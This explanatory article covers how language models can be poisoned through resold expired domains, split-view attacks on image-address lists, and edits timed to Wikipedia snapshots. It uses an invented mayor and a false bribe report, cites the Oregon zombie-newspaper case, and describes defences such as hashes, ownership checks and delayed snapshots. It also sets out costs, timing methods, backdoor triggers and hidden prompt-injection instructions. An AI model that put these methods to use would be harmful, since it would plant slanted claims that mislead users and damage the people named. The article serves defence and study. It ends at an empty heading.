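# Data poisoning and expired domains: how language models can be made to repeat slanted claims, and how to detect and prevent it

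## How web text reaches a language model, and where it can be altered

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how a passage continues by training on a very large collection of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in answering questions. Most of the training text comes from the public web, and many assistants also search the web while they compose an answer. Whoever controls web pages therefore has some influence over the answers. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can also publish pages for an assistant's search to find, which can affect its answers without changing the training data.

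Anyone can publish a page or register a domain (the name in a web address) after its previous holder lets it expire, so neither method requires breaking into a computer. The new holder of an expired domain also gets the existing links to it and much of its reputation.

In an invented example, Nora Velling is mayor of a town named Eastmere. The town's newspaper, the *Eastmere Courier*, closed some years ago, nobody renewed its domain, and a stranger has since registered it. The site looks much the same, but it now carries a false report that Velling took a bribe from a builder. An assistant could repeat that report by two routes, and different people control the text at different points along each.

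### From the page to a trained model

Training begins with a crawl, in which a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. When the crawler requests the *Courier*'s article, the server returns whatever its operator has put there, so the holder of the domain completely controls the text at this point.

How long that control lasts depends on the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes datasets distributed as snapshots, which are stored copies of pages, from datasets distributed as lists of addresses, whose contents each user downloads afresh. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and Wikipedia both produce snapshots. A snapshot from before the *Courier*'s sale holds the newspaper's real journalism, and the stranger cannot change it; the bribe report can enter only later snapshots.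 With a list, the stranger can replace material that the dataset's maker looked at years ago, because users download the pages after the sale. The paper calls this split-view poisoning. It also describes frontrunning poisoning, which works on pages that anyone may edit. The attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if moderators remove it from the live page minutes later.

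Once the text is in a stored copy, the people who build the dataset control what happens to it. Their software extracts the running text and discards menus, adverts and code. This can also remove things a human reader would use to judge the article, such as the look of the site, the adverts around it, and sometimes the date or byline. Filters then remove duplicates, spam and low-quality text. A typical quality filter scores how closely a document resembles good writing. It does not check the facts about Eastmere's building contracts, so a false report can score as well as an equally fluent true one. No one reads the documents one by one, which Carlini and colleagues call infeasible for datasets of billions of samples.

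The model's developer then uses the collection for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions of the text. The article's influence is spread across those numbers and mixed with that of everything else in the collection, so there is no separate entry for Velling that an engineer could delete. In post-training, the developer turns the pretrained model into an assistant using example answers and feedback. This stage can make a model more careful with accusations in general, but few developers will have written an example about the mayor of a small town.

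Post-training does not reliably remove behaviour learned in pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which the attacker supplied 0.1% of the pretraining data and planted four kinds of behaviour. Three of them outlasted post-training, including a preference for one side in ordinary answers. The exception was jailbreaking, in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. However, 0.1% is far more of the data than a person with a single lapsed newspaper site could normally supply.

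### From the page to a search-based answer

The other route is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents or web pages when a user asks a question and gives them to the model as material for its answer. When a resident asks an assistant what people should know about Eastmere's mayor, the assistant turns the question into search terms. The user and the assistant's developer control this step between them. A search for the mayor's name together with "bribe" will bring up different pages from a search for the name alone.

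A search engine then ranks the pages it knows. Its operator sets the rules, and the owners of pages try to satisfy them, honestly or otherwise. Next the system fetches one or more pages from near the top. Here control returns to the holder of the domain, who decides what the *Courier*'s address serves at that moment and may have changed it an hour ago. (Some systems read a stored copy from the search engine, which adds a delay and little else.)

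Finally, the model writes the answer from an input that contains both the user's question and the fetched text. NIST (2025), the United States' standards agency, traces a family of attacks to the fact that generative models take in data and instructions through the same channel, which lets a third party who controls the data interfere with the instructions. The developer can still influence this step by having the model compare pages, name its source or decline to repeat an accusation. An ordinary false report can get into the answer without interfering with the instructions, as long as it is on a page that the model treats as reliable.

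The routes differ enough in timing and cost that a defence built for one may do nothing for the other.

| | Training | Live search |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before answers change | Typically months, sometimes more than a year, for crawl, dataset, training run and release | Minutes to weeks, depending on when the search engine picks up the page |
| Duration of the effect | As long as people use the model; later models may inherit it from the same dataset | As long as the page stays up and ranks well |
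| Cost to the attacker | Domain fees and writing, with no assurance that anyone will train on the result | Domain fees and writing, plus the work of outranking other pages, which is slight where few exist |
| Correction | A further round of training, or a filter placed around the model | Removal of the page or domain from the results, after which the next answer can change |

The best-known price for tampering with training data comes from two large datasets of captioned images, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either one, or about 40,000 items in the smaller. The buyer of a domain could have changed the pictures but not the captions. For text, the domain fee may be just as low, but the buyer of a newspaper's domain can't be sure that a crawler will visit it, that the article will pass the filters, or that a developer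 will choose that snapshot. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also thinks attackers are limited more by access to data that will enter a training set than by how many documents they can write.

### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

Several terms describe what an attacker may plant, and people often use them loosely. The differences matter because each calls for a different test.

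*Data poisoning* is the planting of material in training data to affect the model. The stranger is poisoning data if they publish the bribe report so that future models will be trained on it, even if the attempt fails. If they only want people to read the report and a crawler happens to collect it, the model may be affected in the same way, but this isn't data poisoning because the stranger didn't intend that effect.

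The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied, measured in documents or in tokens (the word pieces that models read). If 100 planted pages of 500 tokens each enter a dataset of 10 million pages that average 1,000 tokens, the rate is 0.001% of documents but 0.0005% of tokens. For some attacks, the number of planted documents seems to matter more than the rate. Anthropic and its partners found that 250 documents were enough to plant one simple behaviour in models of very different sizes.

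A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor might describe Velling accurately unless the question contains some odd string of words, in which case it repeats the bribe story. An auditor whose questions don't contain the trigger will see nothing wrong.

*Belief manipulation* works without a trigger. The poisoned model favours a claim or a side in ordinary use, so anyone who asks about Eastmere's mayor may be told about the bribe. Plain questions can expose this, but only if someone thinks to ask about Velling and knows the right answer.

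*Prompt injection* occurs mainly through the search route. It is text in a retrieved page that gives the model instructions, such as a passage, invisible to human readers, that tells the assistant to leave out any source in which Velling denies the charge. NIST lists suppressed sources and wrong summaries among the demonstrated effects of prompt injection. A false report misinforms the model without giving it instructions. A model trained to ignore every instruction in web pages would therefore disregard the hidden passage but could still be misled by the bribe report.

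### What counts as a slanted claim

A slanted claim is a statement about a person that favours one side and is either false or misleading because of what it leaves out. The bribe report is an easy case, but misleading omissions are harder to judge. Suppose that prosecutors once looked into a building contract in Eastmere, found nothing against the mayor and closed the file. An answer stating only that prosecutors investigated Velling for bribery would be accurate but leave the reader with a false belief. A workable test is whether the claim omits a known fact that would change a fair-minded reader's conclusion. A slanted claim can also favour its subject, as an invented award for honesty would favour Velling.

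Accurate negative reporting is not slanted. If a court had convicted Velling, an assistant should mention it to someone who asked about her record, however much it hurt her, and leaving it out would slant the answer in her favour. Counting unfavourable statements about a politician is therefore a poor measure of slant until someone has checked each one against the record. When the facts are disputed, an answer that attributes the allegation to the person who made it and reports the denial is not slanted, even if the allegation turns out to be false.

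Knowing who published a text is not enough to judge whether it is accurate, because a respected newspaper can get a story wrong and a resold domain may carry a good deal of true material, as a case from Oregon shows.

### How a domain changes hands

Domain names, which the Domain Name System connects to servers, are held on short "leases", as Carlini and colleagues call them, rather than owned. A holder registers a name through a company called a registrar, typically for one to ten years, and must renew it to keep it. Under the rules described in *FAQs for Registrants* (2018) from ICANN, which coordinates the system, the registrar must send reminders about a month before expiry, about a week before, and within five days after. Reminders fail when the contact details are out of date, or when every contact address uses the expiring domain itself, which *Domain-Z*, by Lever, Walls and colleagues,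 calls a "tucked" domain. Either could easily happen to a newspaper that has dismissed its staff.

ICANN's *Domain Name Renewal Complaint* (2017) describes what happens when a domain name with a generic ending such as .com expires. The registrar may allow ordinary renewal for up to 45 days. After the name is deleted, the old holder has 30 days to recover it, usually at a higher price, and then nobody can register it for another 5 days. The name is therefore released 35 to 80 days after expiry and goes to the first applicant. ICANN has no authority to return it to the old holder. Country endings may follow other procedures, and a registrar may also transfer an expired name to a new holder without releasing it to the public.

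Old links, bookmarks, entries in lists of trusted sites and readers' memories all outlast a change in a domain's ownership. Lever and colleagues define *residual trust* as the historical reputation of a domain that passes implicitly to whoever holds it next. In one of their cases, the operator of an unofficial software archive for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, moved to a new domain and the old one expired. Someone unknown registered it while many users' computers were still set to check it for updates, and Debian's maintainers had to ask people to remove it by hand. Lever and colleagues also found that 27,758 of the domains that appeared on public blacklists from 2009 on, or almost 8.7%, had been listed only after they expired and changed hands. Those lists record malware, spam and similar abuse, so the figure shows that people exploit residual trust but does not measure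 how many do so to influence language models.

Automated systems are poor at noticing when a domain has changed owners. Miramirkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, note that visitors unaware of the change range from people browsing to automatic system updates. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, measured the problem in systems that ask people to prove control of a domain. In Maven Central, a software library that checks only once, 15% of the registered names remained after the domain ownership they were based on had ended. For web security certificates, which expire and need renewal, the share was about 3% among new domains. A developer's list of reliable news sites has the same weakness if someone compiled it once and has not checked it since.

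Search engines can also carry a domain's earlier trust over to its new owner. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) explains that spammers buy expired domains because other sites are slow to remove their links, some visitors keep coming, and some search engines counted a domain's age in its favour. Search engine operators do not publish their full ranking rules, so it is hard for outsiders to establish how much of this still holds.

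A defunct newspaper has most of these assets. *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism* (Haas, 2024), an investigation for the broadcaster OPB, found that the website of the *Ashland Daily Tidings*, a southern Oregon paper founded in 1876, reappeared almost as soon as the paper closed. The site listed eight supposed reporters, and software had apparently rewritten its articles from other Oregon news outlets. Some of the bylines belonged to real journalists who knew nothing about it. In an OPB interview, *Southern Oregon newspaper taken over by AI* (Van Wing, 2024), Haas described a reader who had moved to Ashland from California, seen the old *Tidings* delivery boxes around town and taken the site for genuine. The paper's last owner still held the trademark, but his lawyers told him that he could spend $100,000 searching for the operators and perhaps not find them. The site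 was still publishing in January 2025, according to *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025).

OPB says the paper closed in 2023, while a version of the same article in Ashland.news, *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism*, says it closed in 2021 and its parent company in 2023. Haas writes that the domain "became inactive", but doesn't say that the registration lapsed. The motive seems to have been advertising income, and there is no sign of a political aim or of any effect on a language model.

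A smaller case in the same investigation is closer to Velling's situation. Joe Minihane, a British travel writer whose name the false *Tidings* had used, had earlier failed to renew the domain of his personal website. Someone took it over and filled it with third-person text about him, with links to a service that sold school essays. In this case the domain certainly lapsed, and a stranger used it to publish statements about its living former owner.

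### Why a small-town mayor is more exposed

For a trained model to repeat the bribe report, the report must be online when a crawler visits, survive extraction and filtering, and be in a dataset that a developer uses. It must then influence the model enough to persist through post-training, and someone must ask a question that brings it out. The search route is shorter. The page must rank in the search results, the system must fetch it, and the model must favor it over the other information available. A defender who blocks one step on either route stops the report on that route only.

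In both chains, the effect of planted pages depends a good deal on how much other text about the person is available. In the example of 100 planted pages among 10 million, if only 40 genuine pages in the dataset mention Velling, the planted pages are 0.001% of all documents but 71% (100 of 140) of those about her. If 20,000 genuine pages mention the head of government, 100 planted pages about that person would be only about 0.5% of the total about them. These figures are invented and do not estimate the chance that a model will repeat the claim, but they show why an overall poisoning rate can look negligible even when most of the text about one person is false.

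Live search has a similar weakness, known as a data void. When few reliable pages address a question, whatever has been published dominates the results. A false report about a head of government draws denials, fact-checks and rival coverage within hours. In Eastmere, the *Courier* was the most likely to publish a rebuttal.

Obscurity also gives Velling some protection. Few people ask about her, so an attacker has less to gain, and a model trained on text that mentions her only a few times may have learned nothing about her, true or false. Obscurity protects her less in live search, where a single page can supply the whole answer.

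## Finding expired and resold domains in a training dataset

The buyer of the *Eastmere Courier*'s domain can influence a trained model only through pages copied after the sale. To check a dataset, a defender therefore needs to know when each page's domain last changed hands and when someone copied the page. If the dataset is a list of addresses, each user copies the pages on a different date, and split-view poisoning exploits the delay between listing the addresses and copying the pages.

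### How a list of addresses goes stale

The lists that Carlini and colleagues studied are mostly of captioned images. To build one, a program goes through web pages and records the address of each image and the text attached to it. The dataset's maker then publishes the addresses and captions without the images, because of their size and because of copyright and privacy. LAION-5B, a list of five billion images, would fill several hundred terabytes if it included them.

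Months or years later, a user runs a downloader, a program that requests each address on the list and saves whatever the server returns. If a domain has expired and someone has bought it in the meantime, the buyer chooses what the server returns. The list is unchanged, and unless its maker recorded a fingerprint of the original picture, the downloader can't check whether the picture has changed. The buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase includes the new picture. However, the buyer can't add addresses to the list, and people who downloaded the dataset earlier keep the originals.

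Dataset makers still release links to images instead of the images themselves. When LAION (2024), the organisation behind LAION-5B, removed known links to suspected child abuse images, it released the cleaned dataset as links again. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes the same practice and notes that the owner of an address could replace the picture or take it down.

### How much of the data was for sale

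Carlini and colleagues measured the exposure of ten such datasets, mostly in 2022, so their figures are out of date. They looked up every domain from two distant data centres in May and August 2022, and called a domain *expired* only if all four lookups returned a "name does not exist" response. They called an expired domain *buyable* if at least one registrar also listed it for sale that August. They left out names that squatters already held, because buying those is often slow and expensive.

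The table gives their results, along with those for three 2023 datasets they added later. The buyable share is the share of each dataset an attacker could have bought for $1,000 by choosing the domains with the most images per dollar. The item counts in the fourth column are each dataset's size multiplied by its expired share.

| Dataset | Released | Share on expired domains | Items on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 |
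|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 3,900 | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 4,500 | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 96,000 | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) | 2018 | 1.04% | 34,000 | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 143,000 | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 2.9 million | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 11.3 million | at least 0.10% |
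| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 6.7 million | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 12.5 million | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 4.7 million | at least 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 0.14% | 525,000 | at least 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 662,000 | at least 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 318,000 | at least 0.01% |

PubFig and FaceScrub, which have the largest expired shares, contain photos of faces, mostly celebrities', labelled by name. Someone who bought the expired domains could have replaced the photos but not the names. Age explains much of the exposure, since domains on an older list have had more time to expire. But a new list can also contain expired domains. COYO-700M was released during the research, on 30 August 2022, and on that day $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of it. Its makers had spent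 nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains they collected first to expire.

At July 2023 registration prices, $60 a year or less would have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% (one item in 10,000) of every dataset in the study, not just LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, which has 408 million items, that share is 40,800 pictures, at about 0.15 cents each. For PubFig, which has about 60,000 pictures, it is six.

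These shares count only domains that nobody held at the time. A lapsed domain that a new owner had already registered would normally have resolved and been counted as live. The measurement therefore shows how much an attacker could still have bought, and a defender who repeats it will miss domains that someone has already bought.

The attack also requires people to keep downloading images from old lists. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, the three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests. Their servers answered every request for a picture with "not found", so nobody received a poisoned file. Because ordinary crawlers and other visitors also sent requests, the researchers counted a download only when one IP address (the number that identifies a connection) met two conditions. It had to request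 at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, including some from all six, and at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for that dataset. For CC3M, 2,401 IP addresses a month requested pictures, and 64 met both conditions.

By this count, the researchers could have poisoned over 800 downloads. The paper gives the logging period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the monthly rate is uncertain. Each domain's front page offered to return the name to its former owner, but nobody wrote to claim one, which suggests that a defender can't rely on former owners to notice a takeover.

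### What a thousand replaced pictures did

Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling a share of a dataset as small as 0.01% is enough to change a model. They used their own copy of LAION-400M and OpenCLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with text. In the first part of the test, they picked ten everyday categories, such as "apple". For each one, they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose pictures were on domains available to buy, then replaced all 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated image. The attack succeeded if the trained model gave that image the category's label, which happened for 60% of the ten targets.

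In the second part, they paired ten harmless images with captions that LAION's records marked as unsafe. A filter that screens the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion then classed about 90% of those images as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. The domains for each part would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

A thousand pictures are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, but all twenty targets shared one training run, so the model was trained on up to 20,000 replaced pictures, or about 0.005% of the dataset. Ten targets in each part are too few for a precise success rate. The result does show that an attacker who can't change the captions can still plant a false association by choosing which captioned pictures to replace. The model learned to match images with words, and the test involved no claims about anyone, so the result doesn't show that a language model would repeat a false report about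 a mayor.

### A search for real attacks

The method had been available for years, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had used it. They searched for domains that had changed owner and whose images had changed since the dataset's release. They used the date of last purchase in the public registration record to identify changes of owner.

They had the original files for CC3M and examined every domain with more than ten images. A comparison that ignored small visual differences found one suspect, which belonged to a squatter whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. An exact comparison found two more, but neither had changed owners. Their DNS records had lapsed temporarily, and the sites had re-encoded their images.

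LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original pictures, only a numerical summary of each one. By August 2022, 183 million pictures had changed, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious. Many still had their original owners, and others were up for sale.

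The searches of CC3M and LAION-400M found no evidence of a real attack. The CC3M search was fairly thorough, but the LAION-400M search covered only about one in a thousand altered domains and would probably have missed an attacker who changed a handful of pictures. Three quarters of the domains in LAION-400M had changed something, so altered content alone is almost useless as a sign of an attack. In CC3M, checking for both altered content and an apparent change of owner left only three domains to review by hand.

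### What later measurements add

No one seems to have published a repeat of the ownership measurement with data from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent figures concern whether addresses still work. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that, of 371.8 million addresses processed from DataComp, another large list of captioned images, 76.1% returned a file but only 39.6% yielded a usable picture, mainly because many pictures were too small. *Theia* (2026) used 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a list of image addresses with several labels per image. Some links were dead, and some servers could return an error page instead of the picture, so the downloader drew replacement addresses until it had 100,000 complete files.

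Neither figure measures the number of resold domains. A dead link supplies no false material now, but someone may buy the domain later. A resold domain can return a complete, well-formed picture, which counts as a successful download. Checks for failed or damaged files would therefore miss the dangerous case, a resold domain that returns a valid picture.

*Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports an estimate by the security company Infoblox that new owners re-register about 65,000 expired domains a day. In the first half of 2026, these domains made up nearly 20% of all new registrations. Investors and researchers buy some of these domains, and neither figure measures how many appear in a training dataset.

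### Stored text and the next crawl

Language models train mostly on stored text, so the resale of a domain affects only crawls made after the sale. New crawls can be frequent, as when Common Crawl ran one in each of May, June and July 2026. A developer who refreshes a dataset with the latest crawl may therefore replace good text with text from the domain's new owner.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that many sites block crawlers that collect training data, and treats Common Crawl as a reasonable guide to what these crawlers can reach. Someone who has bought a domain to influence models will presumably let these crawlers in.

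The order of the two dates then decides what a defender should do with a page.

| | Domain changed hands before the dataset's maker copied the page | Domain changed hands afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | The text comes from the new owner: quarantine it | The text comes from the previous owner: keep it |
| List of addresses, downloaded now | The maker and the user both get the new owner's content: quarantine it | The maker saw the old content and the user gets the new: quarantine it unless a fingerprint matches |

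### Tracing a change of owner

The defender first groups the dataset's addresses by registered domain, counting subdomains under the name that someone pays to register, and records how many pages each domain supplies and when the crawler collected them. Large blogging platforms need separate treatment, since a blog can pass to a stranger while the same company keeps the platform's domain. Sorting by page count alone would put the *Courier* far down the list. To protect particular people, it is better to start with every domain that mentions them. If 40 pages in the dataset mention Velling, they may come from only a dozen domains, few enough to check by hand.

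The next step is to check the registration history. A lookup shows whether the domain exists, and repeating it on different days guards against a temporary fault. If the domain exists, the public record usually gives the date its current registration began. If an archive holds copies of the site from before that date, an earlier registration must have ended. For example, if the *Courier*'s record begins on 3 June 2024 and the archive has copies from 2009, someone registered the domain afresh in 2024. The record alone doesn't show whether this was a stranger or the previous owner, who may have missed a deadline and bought the domain back.

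The opposite error, missing a domain that has changed hands, is harder to catch. Infoblox explains that a lapsed domain may be auctioned instead of becoming available to the public, and that it can then keep its original registration date. An ordinary sale can also leave the date unchanged. A defender can look for other changes around the suspected date, such as a new registrar, new name servers (the computers that answer lookups for the domain) or new contact details on the site. Each of these also changes for innocent reasons, so several changes together are stronger evidence than one.

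A site can have a valid security certificate and show a padlock in the browser even if the newspaper that used the domain no longer owns it. The padlock shows that the connection is encrypted. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years* reports that researchers found 7,300 certificates that servers were still using after a new owner had registered the domain, and more than 192,000 for domains that had expired. The certificate authorities had revoked only 4.3% of such certificates before they expired.

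Watching domains from now on is easier than reconstructing their past, and the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of software, has a working system. An attacker could buy the lapsed domain of a programmer's email address, request a password reset and take over the account. To prevent this, PyPI checks the status of each domain every 30 days and withdraws verification from the email address if the domain has entered the stages that follow expiry. A name that lapses between checks will probably still be within the period when its owner can recover it, since names with generic endings become available 35 days after expiry at the earliest. PyPI (2025) reports that the system has withdrawn verification from over 1,800 email addresses since early June 2025. The system ignores transfers without an expiry, on the assumption that both parties agreed to them. That assumption is riskier for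 a dataset's maker, because a newspaper's owner may knowingly sell the name to someone who will misuse it.

For domains that remain suspect, the defender compares the pages' subjects, bylines, contact details and linked sites with those in archived copies from before the change. These copies can come from earlier Common Crawl snapshots or the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An article dated before the sale but missing from every archived copy of that period deserves particular attention, because the new owner may have backdated it.

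Web archives have large gaps. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined 1,000 image addresses that no longer worked and found a Wayback Machine record for only 21.3% of them. Newspaper front pages may well be archived more often than single pictures, but a missing copy is weak evidence either way.

These checks reduce the number of pages a defender has to read. In an invented example, a text dataset contains 900 *Courier* pages from a February 2023 crawl and 300 from a November 2025 crawl. The domain's current registration began in June 2024, so the defender keeps the 900 and sets aside the 300. The defender then compares the two sets and finds that 250 of the 300 repeat articles from the 2023 crawl word for word, because the stranger copied the old site to make the new one look genuine. That leaves 50 pages to read, including the bribe report and any old articles that the stranger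 has altered.

At this stage, quarantining pages is better than deleting them, because they stay out of training but remain available for review, along with the reason and the dates. Blocking the whole domain would remove the 900 genuine pages from the dataset, and those may be most of the honest reporting on Velling. A change of owner also doesn't prove bad intent, since a library or a group of former reporters might have bought the name to keep the paper's archive online.

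### Cryptographic hashes

If a dataset's maker saw the original content, checking that the content hasn't changed is more direct than checking who owns the domain. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, changing one pixel or one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The maker publishes each picture's hash beside its address. The downloader hashes each file it receives and discards any that don't match, so someone who buys the domain can remove a picture from the dataset but can't replace it.

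A changed hash doesn't show whether a picture was maliciously replaced or routinely edited. Websites resize pictures, crop them, and save them in newer formats, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared CC3M's 2018 files with a 2023 download. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Rejecting every picture whose hash had changed would have shrunk the dataset to a third of its original size, though nearly all of the 1.8 million altered pictures were probably harmless.

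A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when a picture looks nearly the same, would keep more of the pictures. COYO-700M includes such hashes, but they give little protection against an attacker, who can craft a poisoned picture with the expected hash.

After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the makers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION lists in the table published SHA-256 hashes of the images. An earlier LAION release had contained hashes of the addresses and captions, which do not protect the images. The researchers also added an option for checking hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, all published after the first version of the paper, came without hashes. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, each entry in Re-LAION-5B contains a hash of the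 image file as well as its address.

Publishing hashes helps only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub both published hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified them. LAION made its hashes optional because, according to the researchers, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so exposes no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues accepted this description but replied that large datasets had gone without those checks for a decade. Their reply is convincing as an account of actual practice, and the three datasets of 2023 support it.

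Storing a dataset's images, instead of only links to them, avoids the problem. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose makers archive the images, partly because other people can change what open-web links return. They could do this because the images are in the public domain. Storing copyrighted photographs would carry a larger legal risk.

Hashes are even harder to use on web pages. Adverts, dates and lists of related articles can change a page's code at every visit, so a hash of the whole page may stop matching within minutes. A hash of the extracted article text is not affected by those changes, but it stops matching when an editor corrects a spelling mistake, and sometimes when the developer updates the extraction software. For text, hashes are most useful on copies that the developer already holds. The developer can use them to check that nobody has tampered with the *Courier*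 articles of February 2023 since the crawl, and to find the 250 unchanged articles in the later crawl. Hashes cannot be used to tell whether a page was true when the crawler saved it, so if the first crawl of a site came after its resale, the false report would still match its hash.

### What governments advise

The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security*, guidance on these risks, in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its account of split-view poisoning, including the prices of $60 and $1,000, comes largely from Carlini and colleagues. The guidance recommends that makers of lists attach a hash to every item, and that users discard any item that doesn't match its hash. It also recommends that makers download their own data again from time to time and remove or flag anything that has changed.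 Based on the CC3M figures, this would flag most of an older list, so a maker would need the ownership check to decide what to review first.

The agencies concede that crawled web data has no original version to hash and no trusted editor who would notice a malicious change. They suggest relying on agreement among sources, for instance by accepting a caption for a picture only when the pair appears on many different websites. They say an organisation that lacks the resources to check its data properly should avoid crawled datasets until some system of trust exists.

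Requiring several sources to agree would make it harder to plant a slanted claim about a head of government, whom hundreds of sites cover. The rule works badly for Eastmere, because a true report on the town's building contracts may have appeared only in the *Courier* and would be discarded. Someone with five cheap domains could also publish the bribe report on all of them and pass the test. Before counting sites as separate sources, a defender would have to check whether they share an owner, registration date or text.

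## Finding text planted in snapshots and comment sections

An attacker doesn't need to own a domain to get text into a training dataset, because many websites publish what strangers write. The stranger in Eastmere could have left the *Courier* alone and added the bribe report to Velling's Wikipedia article, or posted it as a comment under other people's blog posts. Ownership checks would find nothing wrong, because Wikipedia and the blogs would still have the same owners. The defender has to find out when a passage appeared on a page and whether anyone could have added it.

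### Why Wikipedia's snapshots were predictable

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site but offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which most datasets that include Wikipedia use. Its share of training data varies widely. Carlini and colleagues note that English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and larger collection of training text.

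In 2022, Wikimedia's software copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number. This took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the start time of each snapshot as it began, and the programs ran at almost the same speed each time, so an article copied six hours into one snapshot would be copied about six hours into the next one.

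The researchers could usually predict to within 30 minutes when the software would copy an article. The snapshots don't record the actual copy times, which added roughly another 30 minutes of uncertainty. Allowing for both errors, they estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy.

### How many bad edits would get through

The success of frontrunning depends on how fast editors remove bad edits. Carlini and colleagues thought it unethical to test this by making bad edits themselves, so they studied existing edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They picked out edits whose comments contained words such as "revert" and assumed that each had undone the edit just before it. About 32% of these reversals came more than an hour after the bad edit.

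They then estimated how often a well-timed edit would succeed. They counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest moment the software could have copied the article and was still there at the latest possible moment. With the best timing, edits to 6.5% of articles would have met this test. The figure is much lower than 32% because they assumed the timing least favorable to the attacker wherever it was uncertain.

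Nobody could have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice, because its administrators would have blocked the accounts long before. But the estimate may be too low for someone trying to alter a single article. It assumes that they try only once and that their edit is reverted at the average speed for Wikipedia. Few people are probably watching the article about Eastmere's mayor, so an edit there may last longer than average.

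Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Of 35 other languages the researchers examined, 22 had a higher rate than English. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so the time when the software reaches any one article varies less. Datasets in these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

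### Random order and delayed inclusion

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when the software will copy a particular one. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism. If the copying lasted 24 hours, a planted edit would be online for about a tenth of that time (2.5 ÷ 24), and roughly 90% of such edits would miss the snapshot. This estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit. It also relies on an average, and an edit that stays up for three days will probably be copied whatever the order.

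The second defence is to hold a copy of each article for a while and apply any corrections made in the meantime before releasing it. On English Wikipedia, editors had reversed about 50% of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so holding the snapshot for a day would leave 10% of them in place. Only corrections from trusted editors should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove something true, such as Velling's denial.

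Both sets of figures cover only bad edits that somebody eventually reversed, so they exclude edits that nobody noticed. Neither defence would stop those edits.

Some corrections also arrive very late. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted every time a page on any Wikimedia site returned to the exact text of an earlier version. Of these returns, 55.1% came within 48 hours and 70.1% within 30 days, while 13.4% took more than a year. The count isn't comparable with the figures for vandalism because it includes every kind of reversal. The sites with the largest shares of late returns were all dictionaries, where routine maintenance may well account for most of them. Even so, it would be optimistic to expect a one-day wait to catch nearly everything.

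### What Wikimedia changed

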